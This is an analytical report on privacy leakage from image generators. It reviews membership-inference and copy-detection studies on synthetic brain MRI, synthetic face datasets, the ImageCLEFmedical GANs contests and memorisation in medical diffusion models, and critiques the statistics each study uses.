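Medical generators often take an image as their condition instead of text. Chang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Mining multi-center heterogeneous medical data with distributed synthetic learning*, trained a GAN on brain MRI scans from three sources without moving the scans to one place. A central generator made the images, and discriminators at each source compared them with the real scans there. The generator took a mask showing the outline of the skull and three regions of the tumour, and produced four matching images, one for each type of MRI scan. The purpose was to build a public database for training software that finds tumours.

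A mask could be even more distinctive than a caption, since hardly any two patients have tumours of exactly the same shape and position. Chang and colleagues tested two attackers.

One attacker had access only to the synthetic database and 600 real slices from the smallest source, half labelled as members of the training set and half as non-members. For each real slice, the attacker found the closest synthetic image by combining pixel distance with a perceptual distance. The attacker then trained a classifier on the 600 slices to distinguish members from non-members using these two distances. On 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from the other two sources, its AUC was 0.65. A more flexible classifier reached only 0.62.

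The other attacker, who could query the generator, entered the mask of each real slice, compared the resulting image with the slice, and trained the same kinds of classifier. Both classifiers had an AUC of only 0.55.

This reverses the pattern with captions, where choosing the condition made attacks far more successful. Even a distinctive condition can't make a model copy an image it hasn't stored, and Chang and colleagues take the 0.55 as evidence that the generator had not overfitted. Their images support this to some extent, because areas the mask didn't specify could look quite different from the real scan, with smaller fluid-filled spaces in the brain, for example.

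That doesn't explain why searching the database worked better. One possible reason is that the masks themselves leak information. Chang and colleagues made the database by rotating, scaling and recombining masks of real patients, apparently the ones in the training set. The database would then contain images with a skull and tumour similar to those in a member's slice, but not a non-member's, even if the generator had memorised nothing about the tissue inside. When the attacker enters the mask of each slice instead, members and non-members both get an image with the right outline, so this advantage disappears.

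The difference between 0.65 and 0.55 may also be partly due to chance. The study had only 36 test patients at the two sources, so the 1,000 non-member slices probably came from at most 36 people, and slices of the same brain are not independent.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the risk of membership inference is low, but an AUC of 0.65 is not low for an attack that needs no access to the generator. They also report no true positive rate at a strict threshold. They tried differential privacy, but it reduced a standard overlap score for tumour-finding software trained on the synthetic images from 0.83 to 0.73.

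A hospital could find out whether the masks are the cause by generating a second database from the masks of patients outside the training set and repeating the search. If members were still closer to the synthetic images than non-members were, the generator itself would be leaking. If the result reversed, the masks would be the cause, and the hospital would need to replace them with artificial ones, because retraining the generator with more privacy protection would not help.

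## Real identities in synthetic face datasets

Face recognition software learns from photographs of thousands of people, with many photographs of each, and most large collections of such photographs come from the web without consent. Several research groups have therefore published synthetic replacements, in which a generator makes dozens of pictures of each invented person. These generators are usually conditioned on an identity, much as the brain-scan generator was conditioned on a tumour mask. If an invented face really belongs to someone in the training set, the release can expose that person even if it copies none of their photographs.

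### Comparing every synthetic face with every training face

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) examined six of these datasets. They embedded every synthetic image and every image in the generator's training set with a face recognition network, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and inspected the 1,500 closest pairs by eye. This is a copy audit because it needs the training set, although they call it a membership inference attack.

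The GANDiffFace dataset and two versions of IDiff-Face came from generators trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr. GANDiffFace also used a second generator, whose training data the search did not cover. DCFace, IDNet and SFace came from generators trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of celebrity photographs.

All six datasets contained several images that closely resembled training photographs. In DCFace, some differed from the original only in small details, and clear cases were easy to find among the closest 100 pairs. In other datasets, the same person seemed to appear in a new pose or under different light. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel published only examples on which several observers all agreed. Their study establishes that leaks exist, but they give no count of leaked images, so it does not show how common leaks are.

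They also discarded many pairs with high scores. Some showed children, who are common in FFHQ and hard for both face recognition networks and people to tell apart. Some synthetic images in DCFace, IDNet and SFace contained no face. In other pairs, the observers were not convinced that the two images showed the same person.

Comparing DCFace's roughly 500,000 images with CASIA-WebFace means scoring about 250 billion pairs. The 1,500 closest pairs would include remarkable lookalikes even if the generator had memorised nobody. Chance could plausibly produce a similar face in a new pose, but it is unlikely to produce a nearly identical photograph.

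### How real faces got past DCFace's filter

DCFace leaked training data even though its developers had tried to prevent it. *DCFace* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator with two stages. A diffusion model trained on FFHQ makes a portrait that defines an invented person. A mixing model then redraws that person in the pose, lighting and expression of another picture, the style photograph.

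Kim and colleagues removed every portrait whose cosine similarity to someone in CASIA-WebFace was above 0.3. They also removed portraits with sunglasses, and together the two filters cut the set from 200,000 portraits to 105,446. But they applied the similarity filter before mixing the portraits with style photographs, which were real images from CASIA-WebFace. They had also trained the mixing model to reconstruct those photographs. A real person's features could therefore have entered the final images after the similarity check.

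The style input was meant to carry little information about identity, because it reduces each patch of the photograph to averages and variation. But when Kim and colleagues used smaller patches, the share of images that matched the other images of the same supposed person fell from 90% to 59%. They suggest that the finer detail may carry identity. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel did not test whether the leaks came through the style input, but a filter on the finished images would have caught more of them, however they arose.

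### How many matches chance would produce

The most striking result in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* is that, across whole datasets, almost every synthetic image matched at least one training image. At the similarity threshold used, the recogniser wrongly matches only 0.01% of pairs of different people. Taken literally, this would mean that almost every synthetic face belongs to a real person in the training set.

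The 0.01% applies to a single comparison, though, and the search makes at least 70,000 for each synthetic image. With FFHQ, the expected number of chance matches is

**70,000 × 0.0001 = 7**

and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^70,000, or about 99.9%. A completely new face would almost certainly have a match.

CASIA-WebFace is larger. Yi, Lei and colleagues built it from the film website IMDb, and their paper, *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014), reports 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people.

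| Real collection | Comparisons per synthetic image | Expected chance matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 70,000 | 7 | 99.9% |
| CASIA-WebFace, by photograph | 494,414 | 49 | almost 100% |
| CASIA-WebFace, by person | 10,575 | 1.06 | 65% |

Photographs of one person resemble each other, so a synthetic face that doesn't match one of them probably won't match the others. Counting every photograph as a separate chance of a match therefore overstates the number of chances, while counting each person only once understates it, because each person has 47 photographs on average. The true number is probably between the two.

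This rough calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent and that a threshold chosen on one collection of faces gives the same error rate on another. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel chose their threshold on a separate benchmark, IJB-C.

They also warn against inferring leakage from these scores, but for a different reason. They doubt that the scores alone can reliably measure leakage, because their observers rejected many pairs that the recogniser scored highly.

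A stricter threshold can reverse the result. *Vec2Face* (2024) counted two identities as the same only if their similarity exceeded 0.7. It found no leakage in DCFace and 24.21% in CemiFace, another synthetic dataset. But it compared both with WebFace4M, a different collection of celebrity photographs, so its result for DCFace does not contradict observers who had seen copies of CASIA-WebFace photographs there.

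### Searching faces that the generator never used

One way to test for leakage is to run the same search against comparable real faces that were not used to make the synthetic ones. A high match rate with the training set suggests leakage only if far fewer synthetic faces have a match in this comparison set.

In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) looked for matches between nine synthetic datasets and real face collections, including collections the generators had not trained on. They used five recognisers and a looser threshold, with a false match rate of 0.1%. Almost every synthetic image matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, whether or not its generator had trained on that collection. The rate was 100% even for SynFace and Syn-Multi-PIE, which were based only on FFHQ. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call such matches "phantom leakage".

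With the EdgeFace recogniser, real photographs in CASIA-WebFace also typically had a match above the threshold among photographs of other people. These pairs were even more similar than CemiFace's images and their closest real faces.

The results for FFHQ are less uniform. The table gives the share of synthetic images with a match there.

| Synthetic dataset | Based on FFHQ? | IResNet18 | TransFace | EdgeFace |
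|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDiff-Face | yes | 19.6% | 89.3% | 99.7% |
| SynFace | yes | 9.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
| IDNet | no | 2.0% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| SFace2 | no | 1.1% | 85.2% | 97.4% |

At a false match rate of 0.1%, each synthetic image should have about 70 chance matches among 70,000 portraits, so every model should find a match for close to 100% of the images. EdgeFace's results are roughly in line with this, but IResNet18 found a match for only 1.1% of SFace2's images, which implies about one false match in six million comparisons instead of one in a thousand. Borsukiewicz and colleagues had set each threshold on another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the false match rate clearly did not stay the same on these images.

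Chance may therefore explain the near-universal matches of 2024, depending on the recogniser. Testing this for the three datasets based on FFHQ requires a control with the same recogniser and threshold that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used.

In the IResNet18 column, the datasets based on FFHQ match FFHQ several times as often as the others do, which may also be a sign of real leakage. But, as with the classifiers trained on a generator's output, the higher match rate could instead come from the general look of FFHQ's images. Only a comparison with held-out portraits from the same source could tell these explanations apart.

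For DCFace, such a control may already exist. Kim and colleagues kept 5% of CASIA-WebFace, apparently about 500 people, out of both the mixing model's training data and the style photographs. An investigator could search DCFace against these people and against an equally large random group from the training portion. The groups need equal numbers of people and photographs, since a larger group produces more chance matches. Each person also has to be wholly in or wholly out, as in the identity split used in *GAN-Leaks*. (A recogniser that guided the mixing model's training may have seen the held-out people, which would make the control less clean.)

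A different collection is a weaker control, partly because it may contain some of the same people. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) found unusually close matches to CASIA-WebFace in GANDiffFace, which they describe as based only on FFHQ. They suspect that FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace overlap. A control group that contains members of the training set will make real leakage look like chance. CASIA-WebFace avoids this problem with Labeled Faces in the Wild by excluding 1,043 people whose names also appeared in that collection.

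An earlier study shows why ordinary real faces are not enough for a control. Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021), in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, compared FFHQ portraits with each other and with faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on FFHQ. Two of five recognisers gave the pairs of real and generated faces a higher average similarity score than the pairs of real faces. One of these two had a false match rate 6.6 times as high for the real and generated pairs as for the real pairs.

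Tinsley and colleagues conclude that people in the training set are 6.6 times as likely to be falsely matched as people outside it. But every real portrait in the comparison came from the training set, so they had no data on people outside it. They also set StyleGAN2 to produce fairly typical faces, which may resemble everyone a little more than two random people resemble each other.

### Copied photographs and copied people

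A face recognition network learns to give all pictures of one person similar embeddings, whatever the pose, light or expression. It can therefore find a person from the training set in a new pose, which a search for copied pixels would miss. For the same reason, a high similarity score does not show whether the generator copied a photograph or made a new picture of the person in it. The score also can't distinguish a memorised person from an unrelated lookalike. To establish that a photograph was copied, an investigator also has to compare details that the network learned to ignore, such as pose and background.

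Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a measure, Scaled Overlap, that takes account of lookalikes. For each synthetic image, they find the similarity s to the closest real photograph. For each real photograph, they find the similarity r to the closest photograph of a different person. The score is

**Scaled Overlap = 100 × probability that a random s is greater than a random r**

A score of 50 means synthetic faces are about as close to real people as real people are to each other. The measure adapts the data-copying test by Meehan and colleagues, but replaces the held-out images with images of other people from the same collection. A second version averages each person's embeddings before comparing them.

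| Synthetic dataset | Real collection | Used to make the dataset? | Score for single images | Score for averaged people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | yes | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | yes | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | yes | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | yes | 20.4 | 43.4 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | no | 26.8 | 47.6 |

Among the pairs in which the real collection was not used, the one in the IDiff-Face row has the highest averaged score. That score is below 50, so the measure gave no false alarms at a threshold of 50.

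CemiFace's high scores led to the discovery that five of the 55 images of each invented person were copies of a real photograph. DCFace had repeated each invented person's portrait five times to make the label more consistent. CemiFace adopted this practice, but the picture it repeated was real. These photographs had never passed through a generator, so they were not a case of memorisation.

Without the five copies, CemiFace's score fell to 49 for single images but only to 89 for per-person averages, so the generated pictures still resembled real people too closely. Borsukiewicz and colleagues trace this to the generator's condition, which came from real faces in WebFace4M. A generator that follows its condition can reproduce a person's identity without memorising anything.

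They also infer from the lower scores for single images that datasets leak identity more than appearance or style. The measure can't support this, because both the single-image and averaged versions use embeddings from networks trained to ignore appearance. Single images may score lower because averaging removes noise from individual pictures.

A score below 50 does not show that a dataset is free of leaked faces either. HyperFace, another synthetic dataset, scored 5.3 for single images against CASIA-WebFace. If a share p of its images were replaced by leaked faces that each scored the maximum of 100, its score would be 5.3 × (1 − p) + 100p, which reaches 50 only when p is about 47%. DCFace's lower scores are therefore compatible with the near-copies that observers found in it. Because Scaled Overlap describes a whole dataset, it can miss the exposure of a few people, as the distance checks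 on tables can.

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, tested individual people, with known members and non-members. Their attacker needs no training photographs, only other pictures of the people in question. In one experiment, they trained the GAN StyleGAN on about 40,000 photographs of 111 people. The attack then had three steps:

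1. Train a classifier to recognise 8,631 people, including the 111, from photographs that the GAN never received.
2. Generate about 17,000 faces and label each with the person it most resembles.
3. Flag anyone whose name comes up more than 20 times, when the average is two.

The attack flagged about 59 people, of whom 41 were in the training set. It identified 37% of the people in the training set and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the 8,520 who were not. A lookalike can easily produce one match but is much less likely to produce 20, and the share of people flagged from outside the training set measures how often that happens.

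The attack became less accurate as the number of people grew. With 880 people in the training set, it flagged about 21, but only three were members, which is little better than guessing. However, a large and varied training set did not protect people with many photographs. Webster and colleagues trained another StyleGAN on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. The attack identified 22.5% of those 80, and more than half of its positive predictions were correct. Patients who contribute far more scans than others could likewise be easier to re-identify.

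### From a face recogniser to its training data

People can also lose track of where a synthetic dataset came from once it is used to train other software. The July 2026 study *Have I Seen You?* tried to recover this history from a face recogniser's behaviour. In this attack, called dataset inference, the attacker has a list of candidate datasets and can submit images to the recogniser and read their embeddings.

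The study trained 11 recognisers of the same design, each on a different synthetic dataset. Training pushes the embeddings of different people apart, and the attack assumes that this separation is greatest for the people in the training data. For each candidate dataset, the attacker averages the embeddings of 500 people and measures how similar another 500 people are, on average, to that centre. If x is this similarity, the score is

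**z = 0.6745 × (x − median of the other datasets) / typical deviation from that median**

The lowest z indicates the dataset whose people are best separated. It identified the correct synthetic dataset for all 11 recognisers, whereas random guessing would get about one right. The test did not include new images from the same generators, so it is unclear whether the recognisers respond only to the exact images they trained on or to any image from the same generator. Either response would reveal which synthetic source the developer had used.

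The attack's next step was to identify the real photographs behind each synthetic dataset. It selected whichever of seven real collections had the lowest score, and was right for six of the 11 recognisers (54.5%). Only two of the seven, FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace, were used to train any of the generators, and the other five were benchmarks included for comparison. DCFace was trained on both, so either answer counted as correct.

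| Method | Expected or actual number correct, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Choose at random among all seven collections | 1.7 (16%) |
| Use the attack | 6 (54.5%) |
| Toss a coin between FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace | 6 (54.5%) |
| Always answer FFHQ | 7 (64%) |

The attack does much better than a random choice among seven candidates, so it may detect something that distinguishes the two training collections from the benchmarks. But an attacker who knew that developers commonly train face generators on FFHQ or CASIA-WebFace would do as well by guessing between those two at random. The miss on Digi2Real is also ambiguous, because the attack chose CASIA-WebFace, which was not a listed training set but shares photographs with collections that were.

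A more informative test would compare the same real collection's score across recognisers. If FFHQ scored consistently lower for recognisers whose generator had trained on it than for the others, those recognisers would retain information about the real source. The overall success rate can't establish this, because there are only 11 recognisers and some have several sources.

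## The lung CT contests of 2023 to 2025

An audit of synthetic faces is hard to interpret without a comparison group of similar real people who were not in the training set. The ImageCLEFmedical GANs task, a yearly public contest, provides such a group for lung scans, because its members and non-members all come from the same cohort of tuberculosis patients. The organisers train a generator on some of the patients' CT slices, then give contestants its synthetic slices and a mixed set of real ones. Contestants label each real slice "used" or "not used". They never get the generator, so every entry is a release-only attack. They also get some labelled members and non-members to practise on, which a real attacker would seldom have.

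A call for participants that ELRA, a language-resources association, circulated on its mailing list describes what is at stake. If synthetic scans contain "fingerprints" of the real ones, they may need the same restrictions on sharing, and if they don't, hospitals might be able to share them freely. The contest can support the first conclusion much better than the second, because a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. (In the 2026 edition, contestants also generated slices of their own, as Regina, Arnaud and Cisneros (2026) describe in *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmed GANs 2026*.)

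### 2023: a simple similarity rule that worked

The contest's first generator was a diffusion model, despite the "GANs" in the contest's name. *Overview of ImageCLEFmedical GANs 2023 Task* (Andrei, Radzhabov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the test set had 10,000 synthetic slices and 200 real ones, and that eight teams submitted 40 runs. Half of the real slices had been used to train the generator.

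The winning team, Montenegro, Neto and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Privacy on Synthetic Images Generated using GANs*, used the structural similarity index in a nearest-neighbour test:

1. Compare the query slice with every synthetic slice and keep the highest similarity.
2. Compare the real slices with each other and find the highest similarity between any two, which was 0.60.
3. Answer "used" if the first value is above the second.

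The rule correctly flagged 77 of the 100 members and wrongly flagged 15 of the 100 non-members, an accuracy of 81%. Random guessing on 200 images would average 50% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The result is almost nine standard deviations above that average, too far for trying 40 runs to explain.

In the practice data, the leak was visible in the closest pairs, but comparing averages would have missed it. The highest similarity between a synthetic slice and a member was 0.74, compared with 0.64 for a non-member. The average similarity was 0.426 for members and 0.423 for non-members.

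The number of synthetic slices probably mattered too. With the 500 in the practice data, the same rule caught 41% of members and wrongly flagged 6% of non-members. With 10,000, it caught 77% and wrongly flagged 15%. A larger release contains closer matches for everyone, but here the members' matches improved more. (The real slices also differed between the two sets, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

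Montenegro and colleagues also tried embeddings from ResNet-50, a network trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs. A rule that ranks real slices by their similarity to the synthetic ones was right 46% of the time with ResNet-50 and 68.5% with structural similarity. The slices are all centred in the same way, which suits structural similarity because it compares local patterns position by position.

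### 2024: a winner no better than guessing

The second edition used two generators, the diffusion model from 2023 and a GAN. Andrei, Radzhabov and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the 2024 ImageCLEFmedical GANs Task*, describe a much larger test, with 4,000 real slices for each generator, 7,200 synthetic slices from the first and 5,000 from the second. They ranked the entries by F1 score:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

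Precision is the share of flagged slices that are members, and recall is the share of members that the attack flags. If half the slices are members, an attack that flags every slice has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667. Only three of the 54 listed runs had an accuracy above 60% on one generator and above 55% on the other, and none of the three ranked near the top.

| Entry | Rank | Mean F1 | Accuracy, diffusion model | Accuracy, GAN |
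|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "used" | – | 0.667 | 50% | 50% |
| Image classifier (winner) | 1 | 0.666 | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Structural similarity | 16 | 0.529 | 71.1% | 59.3% |

The winner flagged more than 99% of members and nearly all non-members. The structural similarity entry flagged 54% of members and 12% of non-members for the diffusion model, and 28% and 9% for the GAN. With 4,000 slices, random guessing would have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so both results are far above chance if the slices are independent.

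Structural similarity may not have produced those results. Another team's run, described as using features from a different network, has the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score on the diffusion model. Two such different methods are unlikely to make the same number of each kind of error on 4,000 slices, so at least one description may belong to the wrong run.

### Whether the early results showed fingerprints

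ImageCLEF's page for the 2025 contest states that the first two editions "demonstrated" that generative models retain features of their training data. The evidence is good for the diffusion model. One attack was right 81% of the time in 2023, and the best 2024 runs on the same model reached 71% with twenty times as many real slices. The GAN appears to leak less, with an attack accuracy of 59%.

The 2024 winning score provides no support, and two generators are too few for a claim about generative models in general. The organisers don't explain how they chose the members. If they kept all of each patient's images in one group, the groups could differ slightly in anatomy or disease, and an attack might detect that difference instead of membership.

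The 2024 contest also used the word "fingerprint" for a generator's recognisable style, which reveals nothing about whose scans the generator was trained on. In a second task, contestants grouped 3,000 synthetic slices by the generator that had made them, and one team did so perfectly.

### Cohen's kappa

In 2025 the organisers replaced the F1 score with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

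**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Here the two sets are a contestant's answers and the truth, so the observed agreement is simply the accuracy. Suppose half the slices are members and a contestant answers "used" for a share m of them. If the answers have nothing to do with the truth, the expected agreement is m × ½ + (1 − m) × ½, which is ½ whatever m is. Therefore

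**κ = (accuracy − ½) / ½ = 2 × accuracy − 1**

Guessing and always answering "used" both score 0, and perfect answers score 1. The formula applies to the 2025 results because their precision and recall figures imply a test of 250 members and 250 non-members.

The change greatly affected the ranking. Two runs had the highest F1 score in the 2025 results, 0.633, but they flagged 92% of members and almost 99% of non-members. Under the old rule they would have won, despite a kappa of −0.068 and an accuracy below 50%.

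### 2025: what the contestants compared

*Overview of ImageCLEFMedical 2025 GANs Task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used another GAN. For practice, contestants received 5,000 synthetic slices, plus 100 labelled members and 100 labelled non-members. For the test, they received 2,000 more synthetic slices and 500 unlabelled real ones.

The best run had a kappa of 0.148, or an accuracy of 57.4%. It flagged 151 of the 250 members, but also 114 of the 250 non-members. For this run, described in *Reverse Engineering Generative Fingerprints in Medical Images*, Barve, Bhedasgaonkar and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the synthetic slices. They then passed each real slice through it and used a threshold on the reconstruction error to decide which slices were members, since an autoencoder trained on near-copies of a member should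 rebuild that member accurately.

This method compares each real slice with its own reconstruction, not with a particular synthetic slice. It is also uncalibrated, so a plain slice that any autoencoder could rebuild may look like a member. Barve and colleagues credit some of their success to pretraining the encoder on other lung scans. They call these scans a tuberculosis dataset, but the classes they list are three kinds of lung cancer and normal lungs.

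The runner-up came closer to a nearest-neighbour search. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *ViT-based Generative Model Fingerprinting*, embedded all the slices with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. They retrieved the most similar pairs of real and synthetic slices, then gave each pair's embeddings to a second network, which judged whether the real slice had contributed to the synthetic one. The kappa was 0.136. (They report combining layers 6, 12 and 18 of a standard network that has only 12 layers, so their description can't be entirely right.)

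The simplest cosine-similarity entry, described by Chandrasekar, Vedajanaani and Vijayalakshmi (2025) in *Detecting Training Data Fingerprints in GAN*, scored 0.016. They embedded the slices with ResNet-50 and, for each synthetic slice, found the highest cosine similarity to any labelled member and to any labelled non-member. Most of these values were between 0.91 and 0.94 for both groups, because ResNet-50 produces similar embeddings for different lung slices.

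This entry is a poor test of the standard attack because it searches from synthetic slices to real ones. Chandrasekar and colleagues describe assigning the final labels to synthetic slices, although the contest asked for labels on the real ones. They don't explain how they converted the synthetic labels to real ones.

### Chance and the best of many runs

The organisers give no margins of error, so the calculations below are this report's own. If the 500 slices are independent, a contestant who guesses gets 250 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × ½ × ½), or about 11 slices. That is 2.2 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.045 in kappa.

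| Run | Kappa | Standard deviations from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (best run) | 0.148 | +3.3 |
| Vision transformer and pair network | 0.136 | +3.0 |
| Cosine similarity on ResNet-50 | 0.016 | +0.4 |
| Distance to clusters, ResNet-50 | −0.116 | −2.6 |
| Distance to clusters, texture features | −0.176 | −3.9 |

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the best run's kappa of 0.148, even though it was the highest of many, as long as the slices are independent. The published table lists 33 runs. If all of them had been independent guesses, the highest kappa would typically have been about 0.09, and the chance of at least one reaching 0.148 would have been about 1.5%. That chance rises to about 4% with 91 runs, the number that Andrei and colleagues report for this task. (Their totals don't add up, since they give 91 and 14 runs for the two tasks but 95 overall.) Many runs were variants of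 the same method, so there were fewer independent chances of a high score than these calculations assume.

The worst result, a kappa of −0.176, is harder to explain. It came from two runs by the same team, which had identical scores throughout and flagged 27% of members and 44% of non-members. Among 33 independent guesses, a kappa this low would occur in about one contest in 700. Reversing every answer would have won the contest with an accuracy of 58.8%.

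Saravanan, Subramaniam and colleagues explain how they produced one of these runs in *Detecting Training Data Usage in Synthetic Images Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2025). They described the texture of each slice by comparing every pixel with its neighbours, and grouped the synthetic slices into clusters. They then measured how far each real slice was from the clusters' centres, treating closeness as a sign of membership. A cluster's centre is an average of many synthetic slices, so one near-copy of a member would hardly move it.

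They had also tried many combinations of features, clustering methods and thresholds to get the best result on the labelled slices. The texture method's kappa on those slices was 0.130. With 200 slices, the kappa from random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.07, so trying many combinations could easily produce 0.130 by luck. That would explain a test score near zero, but not one far below it.

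One possible explanation is that the slices are not independent. According to ELRA's call, the images include middle sections and adjacent slices, so several may come from the same patient's scan. Suppose the 500 test slices come from 100 patients with five similar slices each, each patient's slices are either all members or all non-members, and an attack classifies all five the same way. The attack then gets all five right or all five wrong, so the test is equivalent to about 100 independent images, and the standard deviation of kappa rises to 0.10. The best run would be 1.5 standard deviations above chance and the worst 1.8 below, and neither would be surprising among 33 runs.

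This explanation holds only if the organisers split the data by patient, or at least kept neighbouring slices together. If they assigned slices to the two groups at random, an attack that gave five similar slices the same answer would usually get some right and some wrong, and the spread would stay at 0.045. Andrei and colleagues don't report how they split the slices or how many patients contributed to the test.

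If the spread really is 0.045, something must have made non-members look more like the synthetic slices than members did, which is the opposite of what copying would do. A difference between the groups unrelated to membership could produce −0.176 with one method and 0.148 with another, so the best run isn't reliable evidence of a leak under either explanation. The average kappa of the 33 runs was 0.006.

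### Matching synthetic slices to a training subset

The second task of 2025 produced very different scores. The organisers trained a separate diffusion model on each of five subsets of 2,000 real slices. Contestants received all five subsets, with 2,000 labelled synthetic slices from each model, and had to match each of 25,000 new synthetic slices to the subset used to train its model. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

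The organisers' own team entered both tasks with the same kind of network, as Andrei, Constantin and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Multimedia Lab at ImageCLEFmedical GANs 2025*. For the subset task, they trained the network to give a real and a synthetic slice similar embeddings if they came from the same subset, and different ones if they didn't. They averaged the embeddings of each subset's real slices, then assigned each new synthetic slice to the subset with the closest average. This method assigned 99.04% of the slices correctly. In the membership task, their two runs had kappas of 0.036 and −0.044.

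A network can do well at the subset task by learning what each subset generally looks like. The slices showed necks and abdomens as well as chests, so the subsets could easily have differed in content. One team trained a classifier on the labelled real slices, and it matched 94.8% of the synthetic ones correctly, which suggests that the subsets did differ. A generator has to reproduce the general look of its training data to be useful to researchers.

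The labels also made the task easier. Contestants had 2,000 synthetic examples from each of the five models, so a classifier could learn any differences between the models' outputs. Without training of this kind, standard image features were much less informative, and a conventional classifier that used them was right only 41% to 52% of the time.

None of this identifies members of the training set. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on half of its abdominal scans and holds back the rest. A network that matches the synthetic slices to "abdominal scans" will do so equally well whichever half the hospital used. The subset task is closer to dataset inference, although contestants could assume that the right dataset was on the list.

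Copying may still have contributed to the 99%. Diffusion models trained on only 2,000 slices could have memorised some, and a network that had learned the real slices would recognise the copies. A search for near-copies could check this, using held-out slices from the same subset as a control. Andrei and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may retain information about their source data. But the two tasks differed in both generator and question, so the gap between their scores doesn't show that diffusion models leak more than GANs.

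### A safe generator or weak attacks?

Andrei and colleagues suggest that the membership scores were low either because the GAN left few traces of individual slices in its output or because the attacks were too weak to find them.

The variety of the attacks supports the first reading. They included nearest-neighbour searches, autoencoders, clustering and trained classifiers, and on average they did no better than guessing. Similar methods had worked on the 2023 diffusion model, where Montenegro and colleagues were right 72% of the time with an autoencoder trained on synthetic slices. No run in 2025 reliably found even a small group of members. The highest precision in the table is 60%, from a run that flagged only 40 slices, 24 of them members. If the GAN had made obvious copies of a few slices, an attack that flagged few slices should have been able to pick those out with few errors.

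But many of the attacks had clear weaknesses. Several relied on networks trained on everyday photographs, which had already failed in 2023. Others overfitted the 200 labelled slices. The organisers' network had a kappa of up to 0.50 in training, and Chandrasekar and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 83% in training to 51% on the test.

Some entries may also have had useful similarity scores but poor thresholds. One 2025 entry combined a neural network with structural similarity and flagged 82% of members and 85% of non-members. A stricter threshold might have separated the two groups, but the contest collected only yes-or-no answers, so nobody can calculate an AUC from them. No described entry repeated the exact rule that won in 2023.

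The results make it unlikely that the 2025 GAN produced many obvious copies, but they are weak evidence about fainter traces. Andrei and colleagues don't give the size of the GAN's training set, which would help to interpret the results because the attacks in *GAN-Leaks* weakened sharply as the training set grew. They could learn more about whether the GAN was safe or the attacks were too weak by using the GAN's weights to attack it, and by running the contestants' methods on a second GAN that they had deliberately overfitted. If the methods failed there too, their failure in the contest would be no evidence that the first GAN was safe.

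## Screening synthetic medical scans for copies before release

The lung CT contestants had to look for traces of training slices without access to the generator. A hospital preparing a release has both the generator and the training set, so it can check the synthetic scans for copies and delete any it finds. The reliability of this check depends on the copy detector and on whether anyone has tested it on scans from patients who were not in the generator's training set.

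### Copied patients in CT, MRI and X-ray models

In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained latent diffusion models, which add and remove noise in a compressed version of each image. The training sets were 242 small CT volumes around plaques in heart arteries, 904 knee MRI scans, 1,000 brain MRI scans and 10,000 chest X-rays. They generated as many synthetic scans from each model as it had training scans.

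Their detector is a network that learns by contrast. Its training pulls the embedding of a scan towards those of flipped, rotated and slightly brightened versions of the same scan, and pushes it away from those of other scans. A copy should therefore stay close to its original even if the generator has flipped it. The threshold comes from real scans:

1. For each training scan, find the most similar scan in a validation set that the generator never received.
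2. Set the threshold τ at the 95th percentile of these similarities.
3. If a synthetic scan is more similar than τ to a training scan, count the training scan as memorised and the synthetic scan as a copy.

On average across seven pairings of model and dataset, the model memorised 37.2% of its training scans, and 68.7% of its synthetic scans were copies. The second figure is higher because a model can copy the same scan many times.

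Some of these matches are coincidences. The threshold τ was set so that 5% of training scans have a validation scan closer than τ. But the knee dataset had 904 synthetic scans and only 226 validation scans, so each training scan had four times as many chances of a close match with a synthetic scan. If those chances are independent, about 19% of training scans (1 − 0.95⁴) would match by coincidence. The detector flagged 40% and 48% for the two knee models, so coincidence explains only part of the result.

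Dar and colleagues ran a control on the brain scans and X-rays by searching for matches to real scans that the generator had not trained on.

| Dataset | Training scans with a match | Unseen scans with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI (better of two models) | 30.8% | 2.2% |
| Chest X-ray | 32.6% | 5.9% |

This is strong evidence of memorisation. In the control, doubling the number of synthetic images raised the share of unseen scans with a match to 4.6% and 9.5%, so a threshold suits only one size of release.

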